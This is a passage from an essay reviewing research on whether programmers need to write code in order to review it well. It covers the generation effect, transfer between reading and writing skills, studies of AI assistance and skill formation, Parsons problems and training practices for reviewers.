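Finally, people tend to remember an answer better if they produced it than if they read it, which psychologists call the generation effect. In the classic experiment, some people read a pair of words such as WINTER and SNOW, while others see WINTER and S _ _ _ and complete the second word. Those who complete it usually remember it better.

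Bertsch and colleagues (2007), in *The generation effect*, combined 445 results from 86 studies and found that people who generated material had an average advantage of 0.40 standard deviations over people who read it. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person in the first group would do better than about 66% of the second. McCurdy, Viechtbauer and colleagues later analysed 310 experiments in *Theories of the generation effect and the impact of generation constraint*. Schindler and Richter (2023) calculate in *Text Generation Benefits Learning* that the advantages in those data ranged from 0.78 to 1.09, depending on the type of memory test.

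Schindler and Richter also summarise what affects the size of the advantage. In Bertsch and colleagues' data, it was larger after more than a day (0.64) than in an immediate test (0.41), which is encouraging for anyone who hopes to use the knowledge years later. But it fell from 0.60 for 25 items or fewer to 0.09 for more than 50, and a programmer has to learn far more than 50 things. McCurdy and colleagues found a smaller fall, from 0.88 to 0.63. In both analyses, the advantage was also smaller when people knew a test was coming, perhaps because they then read more carefully.

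The two analyses covered simple material such as words, sentences and numbers. Schindler and Richter's own analysis covered connected text, which is a little closer to code. People either read a text or produced it by filling in missing letters or putting scrambled sentences in order. Producing the text gave an average advantage of 0.41, which was not explained by the extra time it took. But individual studies often found no benefit. Producing the text helped most when it made people think about something the text did not already draw their attention to.

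Research on the generation effect only partly supports the claim that reading skill comes from writing code. It measures how well people remember the specific material they produced, which helps explain why programmers know their own functions well. But reviewers mostly read functions they didn't write. The effect would help them only if they remembered general patterns from the code they had written, as well as the lines themselves.

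Readers may also get some of the benefit without generating anything. According to *Processing strategies and the generation effect*, people who had experienced the difference between generating and reading then remembered the items they read as well as those they generated, apparently because they had changed how they read.

### Tracing, explaining and writing in beginners

If writing code makes people better at reading it, students who write well should also read well. Lopez, Whalley and colleagues (2008) checked this in *Relationships between reading, tracing and writing skills in introductory programming*, using the exam answers of 38 students who had just finished one semester of Java. The students traced code, explained in plain English what a piece of code did, and wrote short programs. They averaged 77% for tracing code without loops, 48% for tracing code with loops, 40% for explaining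 and 37% for writing.

Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2022) found in *Reevaluating the relationship between explaining, tracing, and writing skills in CS1* that students who were good at tracing and explaining code also tended to be good at writing it. The students' scores for explaining and for tracing loops together accounted for 46% of the variation in their writing scores.

Lopez and colleagues suggested that programming skills might form a hierarchy, with knowledge of basic terms at the bottom, tracing and explaining in the middle, and writing at the top. In that case students would need to read code before they could write it, which is the reverse of what Ekrem's argument requires. But the order came partly from the researchers' decision to make writing the score they tried to predict from the others. A correlation is the same in both directions, so they could equally have used writing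 to predict explaining. Something else, such as hours of study or a good understanding of loops, could also have raised all the scores.

Average marks also cannot show whether reading or writing skill comes first, because they depend on how hard the examiners made each question. Simon, Lopez and colleagues, in *Surely We Must Learn to Read before We Learn to Write!*, once noticed that weaker students seemed to write code much better than they read it. The pattern did not appear in data from a second institution, and a proper statistical analysis found no evidence for it.

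Other researchers have repeated the work of Lopez and colleagues. Lister, Fidge and Teague, in *Further Evidence of a Relationship between Explaining, Tracing and Writing Skills*, found a similar relationship among students learning Python at another university. Fowler and colleagues report that Venables and co-authors also found a similar relationship, but that the results depended heavily on the exam questions.

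Fowler and colleagues then used exam scores from more than 600 students on an introductory Python course to test different diagrams of arrows between the skills. Several diagrams fitted the scores about equally well. The original hierarchy was not among the best, although similar ones were. The researchers concluded that scores from a single point in time cannot show which skill to teach first. To find out whether writing improves reading, researchers would have to give some students extra writing practice and others extra reading practice, then test everyone on both.

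### Whether practice at writing carries over to reading

Psychologists ran smaller experiments of this kind in the 1980s and 1990s to test ACT, John Anderson's theory of skill. The theory distinguishes declarative knowledge (facts that a person can state) from procedural knowledge (if-then rules that people acquire through practice). Anderson calls these if-then rules production rules.

Anderson, Fincham and Douglass (1997), in *The Role of Examples and Rules*, give an example from the programming language LISP. The function `car` returns the first element of a list, so this line produces `a`:

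```
(car '(a b c))
```

A person who knows this fact still needs different rules for reading and writing:

| Task | If | Then |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | The goal is to find the value of `car` applied to a list, and x is the first element | The value is x |
| Writing | The goal is to get x from a list, and x is the first element | Use `car` |

According to the theory, practising one of these rules does not improve the other. In 1987 Jean McKendree and Anderson generalised this into a principle called the use specificity of knowledge. It predicts that practice in writing programs will not improve a person's understanding of programs, even though both tasks depend on the same definitions. A 1988 experiment by Kessler gave this some support. One group practised working out the results of LISP code and another practised writing code to produce a given result, and participants were much better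 at the task they had practised.

If skills were this specific, writing code would be poor training for review, and programmers who wanted to improve at reviewing would do better to spend the time reading code. Playing the guitar would still be the best practice for a guitarist, but only because playing is what the guitarist wants to do well.

Pennington, Nicolich and Rahm (1995), in *Transfer of Training Between Cognitive Subskills*, tested the principle more precisely. They used a simulation to predict how far practice in writing LISP instructions would help people work out the results of such instructions, and vice versa. They found substantially more transfer than the theory predicted, which they attributed to declarative knowledge that people had elaborated while practising one task and could then use in the other. However, Anderson and colleagues note that participants were still better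 at the task they had practised.

Practice in writing code can therefore help people read it, which supports Ekrem's case. But if it helps by improving their understanding of what the instructions mean, they could gain the same understanding by reading code or having someone explain it. The reading task was also narrow. Working out the result of a LISP instruction is similar to tracing, whereas a reviewer of the invoice change also has to think of the credit limits.

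Experiments on learning a second programming language suggest that concepts and general methods carry over more easily than fluency in a particular notation. *Transfer of Skills Among Programming Languages* (Anderson, 1995) summarises several. A first lesson in Prolog did not help students write code faster in their first LISP lesson, but it did help them read the LISP textbook much faster where it covered concepts that the two languages share, such as variables and lists. In another experiment, programmers who knew two languages solved a problem in one and then in the other. The second time, they saved time on planning the program but not on writing the code. A reviewer probably needs the concepts more than fluency in the notation.

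The amount of practice may also matter. In 1997 experiments, Anderson and colleagues had people memorise the times of two sessions for each of several sports, and later explained to them the rule that linked each pair. For skydiving, the second session was two days later and one hour earlier in the day than the first, so 5 p.m. on a Saturday went with 4 p.m. on the Monday. For each sport, people mainly practised one direction, such as predicting the second time from the first. Over four or five days, they gradually became better in that direction than in the reverse.

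At first, participants could rely on a remembered example or a rule they could state, and both work in either direction. If programmers develop in the same way, writing should help a beginner's reading most, and help less as their skills become specialised. A beginner who never writes code would then lose more than an expert who stops. This extrapolates a long way from predicting the times of skydiving sessions, but it is worth testing because Ekrem's argument treats beginners and experts alike.

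### Learning a new library with and without AI

The experiment people cite most often in this debate is more realistic. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers to use Trio, a Python library new to all of them. A library is a collection of ready-made code, and Trio is for asynchronous programming, in which a program does other work while it waits for something. All the programmers had used Python for more than a year, and 29 had at least seven years of coding experience.

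They had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, writing a timer that printed a message every second while other functions ran and writing a function that fetched records and handled missing ones. Everyone had written instructions and could search the web. A randomly chosen half also had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could see their code and write complete solutions. All the participants then took a 14-question quiz without AI. It tested debugging, code reading and concepts, but not code writing, so participants earned no points just for remembering syntax.

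The group with AI scored about 50% and the other group about 67%, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The paper gives a difference of 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than the 17 those scores imply. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.010) and was about three-quarters of a standard deviation. People with AI finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference was not significant. Four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second task, while everyone with AI completed it.

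The groups differed least on the code-reading questions and most on the debugging questions. Shen and Tamkin had expected this, because both groups had read code during the tasks but the group without AI had encountered more errors. If writing code were valuable mainly because it teaches people to read code, the gap on the code-reading questions should have been larger. But reviewers also need to find faults and understand concepts, so the results still matter for review. The comparison between question types was exploratory, and each type made up only part of a short quiz.

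#### The role of errors

The median participant met three errors without AI and one with it. Many errors were misspelt names, which taught people little about Trio, but others exposed a misunderstanding of the library. For example, these two lines look almost the same:

```
trio.sleep(1)
await trio.sleep(1)
```

The second line waits for one second. The first creates the pause but never starts it, so the program continues immediately and Python displays a warning. Someone who has seen this warning and worked out its cause is likely to notice a missing `await` in another person's code, while a reader who has only seen correct examples might think the word is optional.

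Participants without AI ran into many more errors of this kind, and the quiz covered the concepts behind them. Shen and Tamkin think that resolving these errors independently helped people learn. This fits the idea that programmers learn from mistakes where faults arise, but the researchers did not control how many errors each participant ran into. A reviewer might learn this too by deliberately breaking working code and watching what happens.

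#### Six ways of using AI

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the people with AI into six groups.

| Pattern | People | What they did | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation, then comprehension | 2 | Had AI write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Code with explanations | 3 | Asked for code and an explanation together | 24 minutes | 68% |
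| Conceptual questions | 7 | Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Delegation | 4 | Had AI write everything | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Growing reliance | 4 | Began with questions, then had AI write everything | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeated AI debugging | 4 | Had AI check and fix their code | 31 minutes | 24% |

The highest scores came from two people who let AI write the code and then studied it. They did better than the average participant without AI. The lowest scores came from people who relied on AI to check and correct their code. Two people are too few to prove much, but their results would be surprising if writing code were essential for understanding it.

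Typing out the code did not seem to matter either. Participants who pasted the AI's code into their program had quiz scores similar to those of participants who copied it by hand. The useful part of writing may be deciding what the code should do and finding out why it fails. If so, a person could do some of that work on AI-written code.

However, participants chose how to use AI. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, points out that stronger or more motivated learners may have preferred to ask for explanations, and would have scored well anyway. Fan also reviews experiments in other subjects, whose results range from clear harm to clear benefit. In one trial, high-school students who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower in a later exam than students who practised without AI. Students whose chatbot gave hints instead of solutions showed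 no detectable loss. People tended to learn more when they did more of the thinking, but none of the reviewed experiments randomly assigned how they divided it with the AI.

#### Limits of the experiment

Shen and Tamkin studied a single session of little more than an hour and gave the quiz immediately after the tasks. They could not tell whether the difference would last, or whether many sessions would add up to a difference in general skill. The quiz covered only Trio, so it cannot show whether anybody became better or worse at reading other Python code. Participants received a flat fee and had less incentive to learn Trio than if their jobs had required it.

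GPT-4o is also much weaker than current models, and a chat assistant leaves more work to the programmer than an agent does. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning further, because people can use them without thinking much about the task. They may be right, but their experiment didn't test agents.

The experiment also compared programming with and without AI, rather than reading and writing code. Like the experiment by Oertel and colleagues, it had no group that spent the same time studying finished code.

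### Practice records from Codeforces

Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, used a much longer record of practice, following 10,419 Codeforces users from 2018 to 2025. Codeforces is a website where people solve programming puzzles and compete in timed contests. Each person has a rating that rises or falls with their results against others, as in chess.

The website does not record who uses AI, so Yao looked for signs of AI use in how people practised. Someone who asks AI for solutions will probably solve more puzzles on the first attempt, need fewer attempts per puzzle and make fewer quick corrections. Yao combined these measures into a single score, the AI-prompt signature.

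Some of the users had reached the finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) or the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), which are supervised and do not allow AI. Among users who had not reached these finals, those whose signature was one standard deviation stronger gained about 18 fewer rating points after the release of ChatGPT, or roughly 6% of the average gain. Among the finalists, the difference was smaller and not statistically significant.

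ICPC contestants who started competing after AI coding tools appeared showed the opposite pattern. Those whose practice had shifted further towards the signature before the contest tended to be on higher-scoring teams, though the result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.055). Yao suggests that some people use AI to replace practice, while others use it to get more out of practice. The qualifying rounds also ban AI, so they would remove most of those who had let it replace practice.

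This explanation fits the differences between Shen and Tamkin's six groups, but Yao could not observe anyone's use of AI. People may also solve puzzles on the first attempt because they are skilled or because they choose easy ones. Practice shifted towards the signature in the years when GitHub Copilot and ChatGPT appeared, but the shift did not clearly coincide with either release. Codeforces contests are unsupervised, so people could have used AI in them too, which makes the ratings a less reliable measure of skill.

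Competitors' ratings and contest scores also measure how well they write working solutions, not how well they read other people's code. If some users did lose practice by relying on AI, Yao's results suggest that they improved more slowly at solving puzzles. Whether they also became worse reviewers depends on how much of that skill carries over to reading code.

### Experienced programmers who stop writing

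Ekrem's warning is mainly for people who can already program, and the evidence about them is much weaker. Shen and Tamkin's participants who used AI scored lower than those who didn't at every level of experience, so even experienced programmers learned less about Trio with AI. But they were still learning something new. Yao's results also concern how fast people improved, and do not show that anyone lost an existing skill.

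The clearest measurement of experts losing a skill comes from medicine. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. Yao cites a 2025 study, by Budzyń and co-authors, of doctors who had begun using AI to help find adenomas. In colonoscopies done without AI, the share in which the doctors found at least one fell from 28.4% before AI was introduced to 22.4% afterwards.

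The AI helped the doctors find adenomas, the same task that they later did worse. Finding an adenoma is somewhat like finding a fault in code, so the equivalent for programmers would be relying on an AI reviewer and then having to find faults without it. The study therefore supports Ekrem less than it might seem to, because it gives more reason to worry about reviewers who leave the search for faults to AI than about reviewers who have stopped writing code.

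Other evidence suggests that AI need not make experts worse. Yao also describes a three-month experiment that Autor and co-authors ran with patent lawyers. When the lawyers later did a task without AI, the senior lawyers who had used it did better than those who had not. Junior lawyers who had used AI did no better on average than those who had not, but their results were more often either good or poor. Three months may be too short for an expert to lose much skill, and the lawyers had been using AI to help them draft documents, not just reviewing drafts it had written.

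Neither Shen and Tamkin nor Yao followed experienced programmers who had stopped writing code but still reviewed it. To test Ekrem's claim, researchers could ask some experienced reviewers to keep writing code and others to leave it to agents, and give both groups the same amount of reviewing. Every few months, both groups would look for known faults in unfamiliar code changes. Comparing reviewers who already write a lot of code with those who no longer do would be easier but less reliable, because people who enjoy programming may both write more and review more carefully.

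## The case that reading skill can be built without much writing

Programming teachers were comparing writing code with studying it decades before AI could write programs. They had some beginners write programs from scratch and others study, complete or rearrange someone else's code, then tested both groups.

### Completing unfinished programs

The simplest alternative to writing a program is to study a worked example, a problem shown with its solution. Beginners often learn more from worked examples than from solving the same problems. Ericson, Pearce and colleagues (2023) explain this with cognitive load theory in *Multi-Institutional Multi-National Studies of Parsons Problems*. Writing a program may take up all of a beginner's limited working memory, leaving none for learning the pattern behind the solution.

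But a learner can also glance at an example and learn little from it. The educational researcher Jeroen van Merriënboer tried to prevent this by giving learners programs to finish or change. A simple task of this kind might look like this:

```
def largest(amounts):
    best = amounts[0]
    for amount in amounts:
        ____________________
            best = amount
    return best
```

The missing line is `if amount > best:`. To supply it, a learner has to work out that `best` holds the largest amount found so far.

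Van Merriënboer (1990), in *Strategies for Programming Instruction in High School*, compared two matched groups of 28 and 29 volunteers on a ten-lesson course. One group, the completion group, modified and extended existing programs, while the other designed and wrote new ones. The completion group ended up better at constructing programs, and fewer of its members dropped out. It also made better use of templates, which are much the same as programming plans.

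*Strategies for computer-based programming instruction* (van Merriënboer and de Croock, 1992) reports a similar advantage among 40 undergraduates who spent two and a half hours learning to write simple drawing programs. Students who completed partly written programs used templates better in a construction test and did better on a multiple-choice test of the language's statements. Those who wrote new programs often had to stop and search for useful examples, while the completion group had most of what they needed in front of them. The researchers suggested that learners pick up templates more easily when they can't finish a task without studying the code.

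These results count against the idea that people learn programming plans only by writing whole programs, but they are less encouraging about reading. In the high-school experiment, students who worked on existing code were neither detectably better nor detectably worse at interpreting programs than students who wrote more from scratch. With fewer than 30 students in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference in either direction. Van Merriënboer also warned that students could apparently use templates without understanding how they worked.

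### Putting given lines in order

In a Parsons problem, learners write no code at all. They receive the lines of a program in the wrong order and have to rearrange them. Dale Parsons and Patricia Haden, who taught at a polytechnic in New Zealand, introduced these puzzles in 2006. For the original invoice function, a puzzle might contain these lines:

```
return total
if not invoice.paid:
total = 0
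if invoice.paid:
for invoice in invoices:
total = total + invoice.amount
```

The learner has to order and indent the lines so that they calculate what a customer owes. One line, `if invoice.paid:`, is a distractor and doesn't belong in the solution.

Solving such a puzzle is typically faster than writing the same program and leads to equivalent learning gains, according to the 2023 report by Ericson and colleagues. *Parsons Problems and Beyond* (Ericson, Denny and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment with a visual programming language in which the puzzles saved students nearly half of the problem-solving time. In *Parsons Problems to Scaffold Code Writing* (2023), Hou, Ericson and Wang offered some of their 89 undergraduates a Parsons problem as help while they wrote code. These students did better during practice and worked more efficiently than students without help, and both groups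 reached the same level on the final test.

If beginners learn as much from rearranging code as from writing it, and do so in less time, an hour of rearranging may teach them more. But equal test scores can also mean a study was too small to detect a difference. The 2022 review covered 141 papers and found no large-scale attempts to replicate the claimed benefits. Many of the tests also measured programming in general, so they can't show whether students became better at reading unfamiliar code.

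Students can also solve a Parsons problem without understanding much of it. In the example above, `total = 0` has to come before the line that adds to the total, and the loop has to come before any line that uses `invoice`. Only the choice between the two conditions requires the learner to think about what a customer owes. In one study from the 2022 review, students solved the puzzles about equally well with meaningful variable names and with single letters. Since good names usually help people understand code, this suggests that some students relied on the form of the lines instead of their meaning.

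Distractors can make learners think harder about meaning. Parsons based hers on mistakes she saw students make every year, and hoped the puzzles would teach students to recognise them. The experiments and interviews in the 2023 report gave this hope some support. But in *Distractors in parsons problems decrease learning efficiency for young novice programmers* (2016), distractors reduced learners' success at completing the puzzles by 26% and increased the time they took by 14%, without improving their performance on a later task. Planted faults may therefore waste a beginner's time if the code is already difficult.

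Some newer puzzles require the learner to do more than put lines in order. Codespec, a practice tool described in *Learning_to_Program != "One-Size-Fits-All"* (2025), can leave gaps in some lines and put a fault in another for the learner to fix. This is closer to a reviewer's work because the learner also has to judge whether a line is correct.

Puzzles and examples may also become less useful with experience. The advantage of worked examples shrinks as learners gain expertise, and can reverse. In one study, 30% of undergraduates said they would rather write the code than solve the equivalent puzzle. An experienced reviewer would probably gain little from a well-explained example of a running total, but might learn something from an unexplained fault in the same code.

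### Predicting and explaining

Sue Sentance and her colleagues developed a sequence of classroom activities called PRIMM, for predict, run, investigate, modify and make. With the invoice function, pupils would first predict the total for three invoices and then run the program to check. They would investigate it by tracing values or answering questions, then modify it to leave out disputed invoices. They would make a similar program of their own only at the end, after studying a working one.

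In a study of several hundred pupils aged 11 to 14, those who followed PRIMM lessons did better on a final test than a comparison group. The researchers did not randomly assign pupils to the groups, so differences between schools or teachers may have contributed. PRIMM also combines several activities, including some writing, so the study cannot show how much the predictions mattered.

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) looks more closely at what happens when people try a problem before they see an answer. In its experiment, 124 adults solved logic puzzles in which they used five clues to put six objects in order. During the middle part, some participants could ask for help from a simulated AI that was always right, and each request revealed one object's position. Everyone then solved more puzzles without help.

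People who spent a larger share of their time working independently improved more. After the researchers accounted for this share and for initial ability, the number of help requests made no clear difference. Nobody assigned participants to wait before asking for help, so those who waited longer may have been more persistent. The researchers did randomly vary whether participants could get help and how many points they lost for using it. Participants who lost few points for using help improved by 1.32 correctly placed objects per minute, compared with 1.95 for those who had no help available, but this difference was not statistically significant by the usual standard.

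Self-explanation, or explaining code in one's own words, also makes reading more active. In a 1995 experiment, Katerine Bielaczyc, Peter Pirolli and Ann Brown taught some students to explain their LISP study materials to themselves and to check their understanding. These students later solved programming problems better than students who had used similar materials without the training. *To Read or to Rotate* (Endres, Fansher and colleagues, 2021) also cites research by Richard Mayer, who found that learners who put technical information into their own words could apply it more broadly.

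These findings fit Pennington's observation that programmers' answers changed more when they thought aloud. However, researchers mostly measured whether students could solve programming problems afterwards. Self-explanation could plausibly help reviewers find faults too, but the researchers did not test this.

### Training in technical reading

Endres and colleagues tested whether practice in reading technical prose would help people learn to program. They randomly assigned 97 University of Michigan students with no programming experience, all taking a first programming course, to weekly two-hour sessions in either technical reading or spatial skills. Spatial training, which involves tasks such as imagining how an object looks after a rotation, had helped beginners with programming in earlier studies.

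The reading group practised vocabulary, learned to use figures and the structure of a text to find its main points, and summarised parts of computer science papers. After nine weeks, 57 students (29 from the reading group and 28 from the spatial group) had attended enough sessions and taken the final programming test.

The reading group did better on the final test (p = 0.02), but the effect was small (f² = 0.10). The type of training accounted for about 9% of the variation in final scores that students' initial programming scores did not explain. The clearest difference was in tracing, where the reading group answered about one more question out of nine correctly. The groups did not differ significantly on questions about definitions or on choosing code to complete a program.

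This is encouraging because the reading group practised with prose and still did better at following code. But several features of the experiment make the result uncertain:

- Both groups were also learning to program in their course, so reading was an addition to that course and not a replacement for writing code.
- There was no untrained group for comparison. Only five of the students who had dropped out took the final test, too few for a useful analysis.
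- The reading group did not do significantly better than the spatial group on a general reading test, so it is unclear which skill had improved.
- The reading group started with better spatial ability, averaging 21.6 out of 30 on one test against 17.5 for the others. The main analysis adjusted for initial programming scores but not for this difference, and spatial ability was itself linked to programming performance.

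Students' opinions did not match the test results. In the reading group, 17.9% thought the sessions had helped with their course, compared with 40.2% of the spatial group, although the difference was not statistically significant. Many in the reading group wanted more programming practice. A team trying out a training method for reviewers should therefore test what the reviewers can do afterwards, since their opinions of the method may be misleading.

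### Following an expert's gaze

Another idea is to show novices what experts pay attention to. The *GazePrinter* tool did this with eye-tracking data from three experienced programmers. It marked the ten files they looked at most and displayed coloured bars next to the code to show where their attention was strongest.

The novices' route through the files became more like the experts' (d = 0.77, a fairly large difference), but this did not clearly help them. The 19 novices who used the tool were not significantly faster than the 19 who worked without it. They did no better at small changes, such as altering the colour of a button, and did not report significantly less mental effort. They rated their understanding of the codebase at 5.1 out of 10, compared with 3.9 in the other group. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.063), but it is a reason for caution because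 the tool users' task scores were no higher.

*GazePrinter* describes two earlier experiments that found benefits from guiding people's attention, one of them during code review. Both used short, single-file programs, where a reader has less to connect. In a larger codebase, a coloured bar can lead a novice to the right line without explaining why an expert stopped there. If the expert also said "I'm checking who else uses this total", the novice would have a question to ask about the next change.

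### The comparison with radiology

Radiologists become experts at judging things they don't make. Trainees learn by reading many scans, committing to an interpretation of each and comparing it with a senior colleague's report or later test results. In Britain, specialists who read breast-screening images also test themselves regularly on difficult cases with known outcomes, then see which abnormalities they missed.

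Radiology shows that people can become expert judges without making what they judge, but it doesn't show that code reviewers would lose nothing by giving up writing code. Radiologists have no equivalent of writing code, so nobody can compare those who practise it with those who don't. Their years of medical training also help them understand what they see.

Code also varies more than anatomy. Human bodies are much alike, so patterns from one scan often apply to the next, while two codebases may have completely different designs. Whether code is faulty also depends on what it is meant to do, whereas a tumour is present or absent whatever anyone intended. The condition `and invoice.overdue` is correct in a function that chooses reminder letters and wrong in one that sets credit limits, so a reviewer can't recognise the fault from the line alone. Practice with known cases is therefore likely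 to help most with faults that look similar across programs, such as a missing "not" or a loop that stops too early.

### When reading teaches

Taken together, these studies and the comparison with radiology suggest four conditions under which people learn from reading.

Readers should make a prediction or attempt an answer before they see the solution. Completion tasks and PRIMM lessons both require this, and the logic-puzzle experiment gives it some indirect support. A wrong prediction also shows readers that their mental model needs correcting, which they might have missed had they seen the answer first.

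They should also find out promptly what they missed, because a person who never hears about a mistake has little chance of correcting the habit behind it. In the logic-puzzle experiment, everyone saw the correct solution after each puzzle. The 75 participants who never asked the AI for help went from correctly placing about two objects per minute to almost four within an hour. The experiment had no group without this feedback, so it is uncertain how much the feedback contributed.

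The third condition is that readers explain the code in their own words. Otherwise they may learn to use a pattern without understanding it, as van Merriënboer suspected of his students. The last condition is that they see varied cases. It has the least direct support from the experiments, but it follows from the theory of plans. Someone who has seen only running totals that start at zero has no way to learn which parts of the pattern can change.

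Ordinary code review often fails to meet these conditions. The reviewer of the invoice change sees the finished code and its description together, isn't asked for a prediction, and can approve the change without explaining it. If the credit limits turn out to be wrong three months later, another programmer may fix them without telling the reviewer. If nobody notices the error, the approval looks correct. Comments from other reviewers provide some prompt feedback, but only about faults those reviewers noticed. Someone who always works on the same few files may also see little variety.

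A reviewer could therefore read thousands of changes and improve slowly, even if reading is a good way to learn in principle.

### Practice for people who mostly review

Teams could change how they review to meet more of these conditions. The table lists four possible practices and the closest evidence for each. None of that evidence comes from professional code reviewers, so all four are still proposals for how to train them.

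| Practice | In the invoice example | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Review changes with known faults | Review the original change, then read the later report about the credit limits | Distractors in Parsons problems, with mixed results |
| Predict a change before opening it | Read the request for new letters and list the files that should change | PRIMM lessons in schools |
| Explain the change back | Say from memory who owes what under the new rule, and which code uses the total | Self-explanation among students |
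| Write a small share by hand | Write `amount_overdue` and leave the rest to an agent | Completion tasks for beginners |

#### Known faults

A team could take some of the faults for such exercises from its own history, as Yang and colleagues did with open-source projects for their benchmark. Reviewers would see each change as it first appeared, write their comments and then read about the bug. The collection should also include changes with no known faults, so that reviewers can't assume every change has one. Beginners may need easier code or fewer faults, given the 2016 results on distractors.

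AI reviewers could also give quick feedback on everyday changes. A person would write their own comments first, then read the AI's comments and check them against the code to find any faults they had missed. A reviewer who started with the AI's comments would get the answers without having looked for them.

AI explanations of code need checking too. *A Systematic Literature Review of the Use of GenAI Assistants* (Qiao, Shihab and Hundhausen, 2025) covers 31 studies from 2022 to 2024, in which these explanations were often inaccurate or unclear. Current models are much better, but a beginner still can't easily recognise the occasional wrong explanation.

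#### Predictions and explanations

Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues observed that experienced reviewers already form expectations from a change's description. Writing a prediction down makes it harder to adjust afterwards to fit the code. The prediction should also cover what the change must not affect. For the invoice change, predicting that "credit limits stay the same" would give the reviewer something to check beyond the new condition.

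An explanation is only useful as practice if someone or something can show when it is wrong. The author may not be able to do this for AI-written code, so it is more reliable to run the program on a case the reviewer has just explained. An AI could also ask questions about the change, as in the experiment by Martin-Lopez and colleagues.

#### A small share of writing

No experiment has established how much code a reviewer needs to write, or whether an experienced reviewer needs to write any. The completion experiments suggest that beginners can learn from writing only part of a program if they have to understand the rest to do it. By that reasoning, a reviewer would learn more from writing one function that has to fit into unfamiliar code than from writing a larger standalone program.

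Shen and Tamkin's results suggest that reviewers should also keep doing some debugging. A reviewer with only an hour a week to spare may therefore get better practice from finding out why an agent's program fails than from writing another routine function that works the first time.
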